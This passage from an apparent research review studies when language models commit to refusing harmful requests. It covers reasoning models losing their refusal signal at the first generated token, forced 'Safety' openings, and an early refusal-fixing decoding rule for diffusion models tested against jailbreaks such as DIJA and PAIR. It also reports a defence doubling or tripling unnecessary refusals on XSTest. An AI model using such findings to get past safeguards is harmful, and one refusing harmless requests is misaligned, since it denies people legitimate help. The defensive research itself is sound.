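where *h* is the activation at that layer and token. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model had fairly similar signals while reading the prompt. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models and fell sharply in the reasoning models. Yang and colleagues call this *onset refusal collapse*.

The measure is how much the gap between the two models' signals widens from the last prompt token to the first generated token, divided by the average absolute strength of the four signals (one per model at each token). If the chat model's signal stays at 4 while the reasoning model's falls from 3 to 1, the gap widens from 1 to 3 and the average strength is 3, so the result is 2/3, or 67%. Across 100 harmful prompts per pair, the averages were 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen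 pair and 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair. The measure also rises if the chat model's signal grows while the reasoning model's stays level, so it has to be read together with each model's separate curve.

The comparison is uneven because a chat model's first generated token starts its response, often with "I'm sorry", while a reasoning model's first token starts its trace. Yang and colleagues chose the attention heads behind their vectors partly by their effect on whether the chat model's next token would be "Sure" or "I". The vectors may therefore partly measure whether a model is about to write a refusal phrase, which a reasoning model would not be expected to do at the start of a trace. The distilled Llama model's signal also dropped on harmless requests, which fits this explanation, though the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's signal stayed comparatively stable.

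Forcing the reasoning trace to begin with the single word "Safety" cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Longer safety phrases, of up to eight tokens, were not consistently better.

Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token to insert at the start of the trace, which lowered these rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. A token trained the same way but placed before the prompt gave no protection. However, the token at the start of the trace also raised the error rate on XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals, from 5.2% to 11.6% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen model.

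The resampling results suggest that the outcome depends more on the first sentence than on the first token. Yamaguchi and colleagues used two of the same models, and all 28 of the openings they list begin with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that always led to refusal. Yang and colleagues also found that most traces begin with one of these words, even when the model eventually refuses. In the last layers, both words overtake the usual refusal words whatever the final outcome. So the choice between "Okay" and "Alright" probably has little effect on the outcome, and the words after it have more.

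Forcing the word "Safety" is consistent with this, because it changes how the sentence is likely to continue. It shows that an unusual first token can redirect the trace, but it doesn't show that the usual first token had committed the model to comply. Resampling after "Okay" and again after the full sentence would measure how much each contributes.

### Models that fill in text out of order

In all the models so far, the first tokens to be written are also the first tokens of the text. A *diffusion language model* works differently. The common masked type starts with a response made up entirely of blanks and fills them in over a series of *denoising steps*:

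1. The model predicts a probability for every vocabulary token at every position, using the prompt and all the tokens filled in so far.
2. The decoder chooses some of the blank positions and fixes the most probable token at each.
3. The model makes new predictions for the remaining blanks, and the process repeats until none are left.

The decoder might fix "sorry" in the second position, then "can't" further along, and finally "I'm" at the start. Researchers call this committing a token, and it happens explicitly at a recorded step. Committing a token does not necessarily commit the output to an outcome, since a response containing "sorry" could still go on to help.

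In a model that fills in text out of order, the commitment point is a denoising step instead of a position in the text. To find it by resampling, an investigator would keep the tokens already settled at a given step and have the model fill in the rest many times. As with left-to-right models, this works only if the decoder makes some of its choices at random.

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied refusal in two models that fill in text out of order, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). When the models refused, "sorry" and "can't" became the leading predictions within the first 8% of denoising steps, at positions in the first 2% to 8% of the response.

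To separate the effect of time from that of position, researchers fixed a phrase before the first denoising step and varied its position in a 128-token response. They tested the chat and base versions of LLaDA, which normally gave unsafe responses to 1.3% and 86.3% of harmful requests, respectively.

| Position of the phrase | Chat version with an offer of help | Base version with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
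| Start | 93.9% | 7.7% |
| 12.5% of the way through | 71.9% | 16.6% |
| 25% | 51.1% | 35.1% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 29.7% | 41.9% |

A phrase fixed early in the process affected the outcome even when it appeared late in the text, although it had the strongest effect at the start of the text. Dream followed the same pattern, but an offer of help placed halfway through or later raised its chat version's rate only from 1.9% to 5.1%. One LLaDA response began with a refusal but gave harmful instructions after the inserted offer. The first words of a diffusion model's response are therefore a less reliable sign of the outcome.

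When a token becomes fixed also matters. Wang and colleagues fixed a refusal word at a chosen step if it was the top prediction at any blank position. In the base versions, doing this in the earliest steps lowered the rate of unsafe responses, but doing it after step 8 had little effect.

### Fixing refusal tokens early

While generating unsafe responses, LLaDA often predicted a refusal that never became part of the text. Wang and colleagues identified a set of refusal tokens that the chat version favoured much more than the base version on harmful prompts. One of these tokens was the leading prediction at some point during generation in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses and all of its safe ones. However, the decoder fixed a refusal token in only 4.1% of the unsafe responses, compared with 98% of the safe ones. A refusal token was also the leading prediction for an average of 7.4 consecutive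 steps in unsafe responses and 21.3 in safe ones.

They use this in a decoding rule that needs no further training. For each position *i* and step *t*, the *refusal mass* is the total probability of the refusal tokens,

*m*(*i*, *t*) = Σ over refusal tokens of *p*(token at position *i*, step *t*),

and the *compliance mass* is the same sum over ten words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". Within the first eight steps and the first eight positions, the rule fixes the most probable refusal token at a blank position if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

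- The refusal mass is above a threshold, 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream.
- It exceeds the compliance mass by at least 0.001.
- At least one refusal token is among the ten most probable tokens.

The rule can fix at most two tokens per response. Its thresholds are low, so it can act when refusal words have little of the probability. Suppose "sorry", "cannot" and "unable" have probabilities of 0.012, 0.005 and 0.003 at a position in LLaDA, and the compliance words total 0.010. The refusal mass is 0.020, which is enough for the rule to fix "sorry" if the third condition also holds and the pattern lasts three steps, even though 97% of the probability is on tokens in neither group. The rule therefore pushes the output towards refusal while the outcome may still be open, rather than detecting that the output is already committed to refusal.

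The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe response. The attack is DIJA, a jailbreak designed for diffusion models.

| Test set | LLaDA, standard | LLaDA, with the rule | Dream, standard | Dream, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT with attack | 8.63 | 6.71 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
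| JailbreakBench with attack | 8.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 23.25 | 10.00 | 5.25 |
| HarmBench with attack | 40.50 | 34.00 | 26.50 | 12.75 |

The rule reduced unsafe responses in every comparison except LLaDA on StrongREJECT, which had one more unsafe response among 313. Many of the other differences are also only a few responses. The clearest gains are on HarmBench, though most of LLaDA's unsafe responses there remained. Against PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompts after each failure, LLaDA's rate of unsafe responses fell from 48% to 36%.

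Variations on the rule give weak evidence about which parts matter, because each percentage point on JailbreakBench is a single response. With the attack, standard decoding gave 8%, the full rule gave 6%, dropping the requirement of three consecutive steps gave 7%, and fixing random tokens gave 9%. Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a percentage point, but neither task includes harmless requests that look dangerous, where a bias towards refusal would do the most harm.
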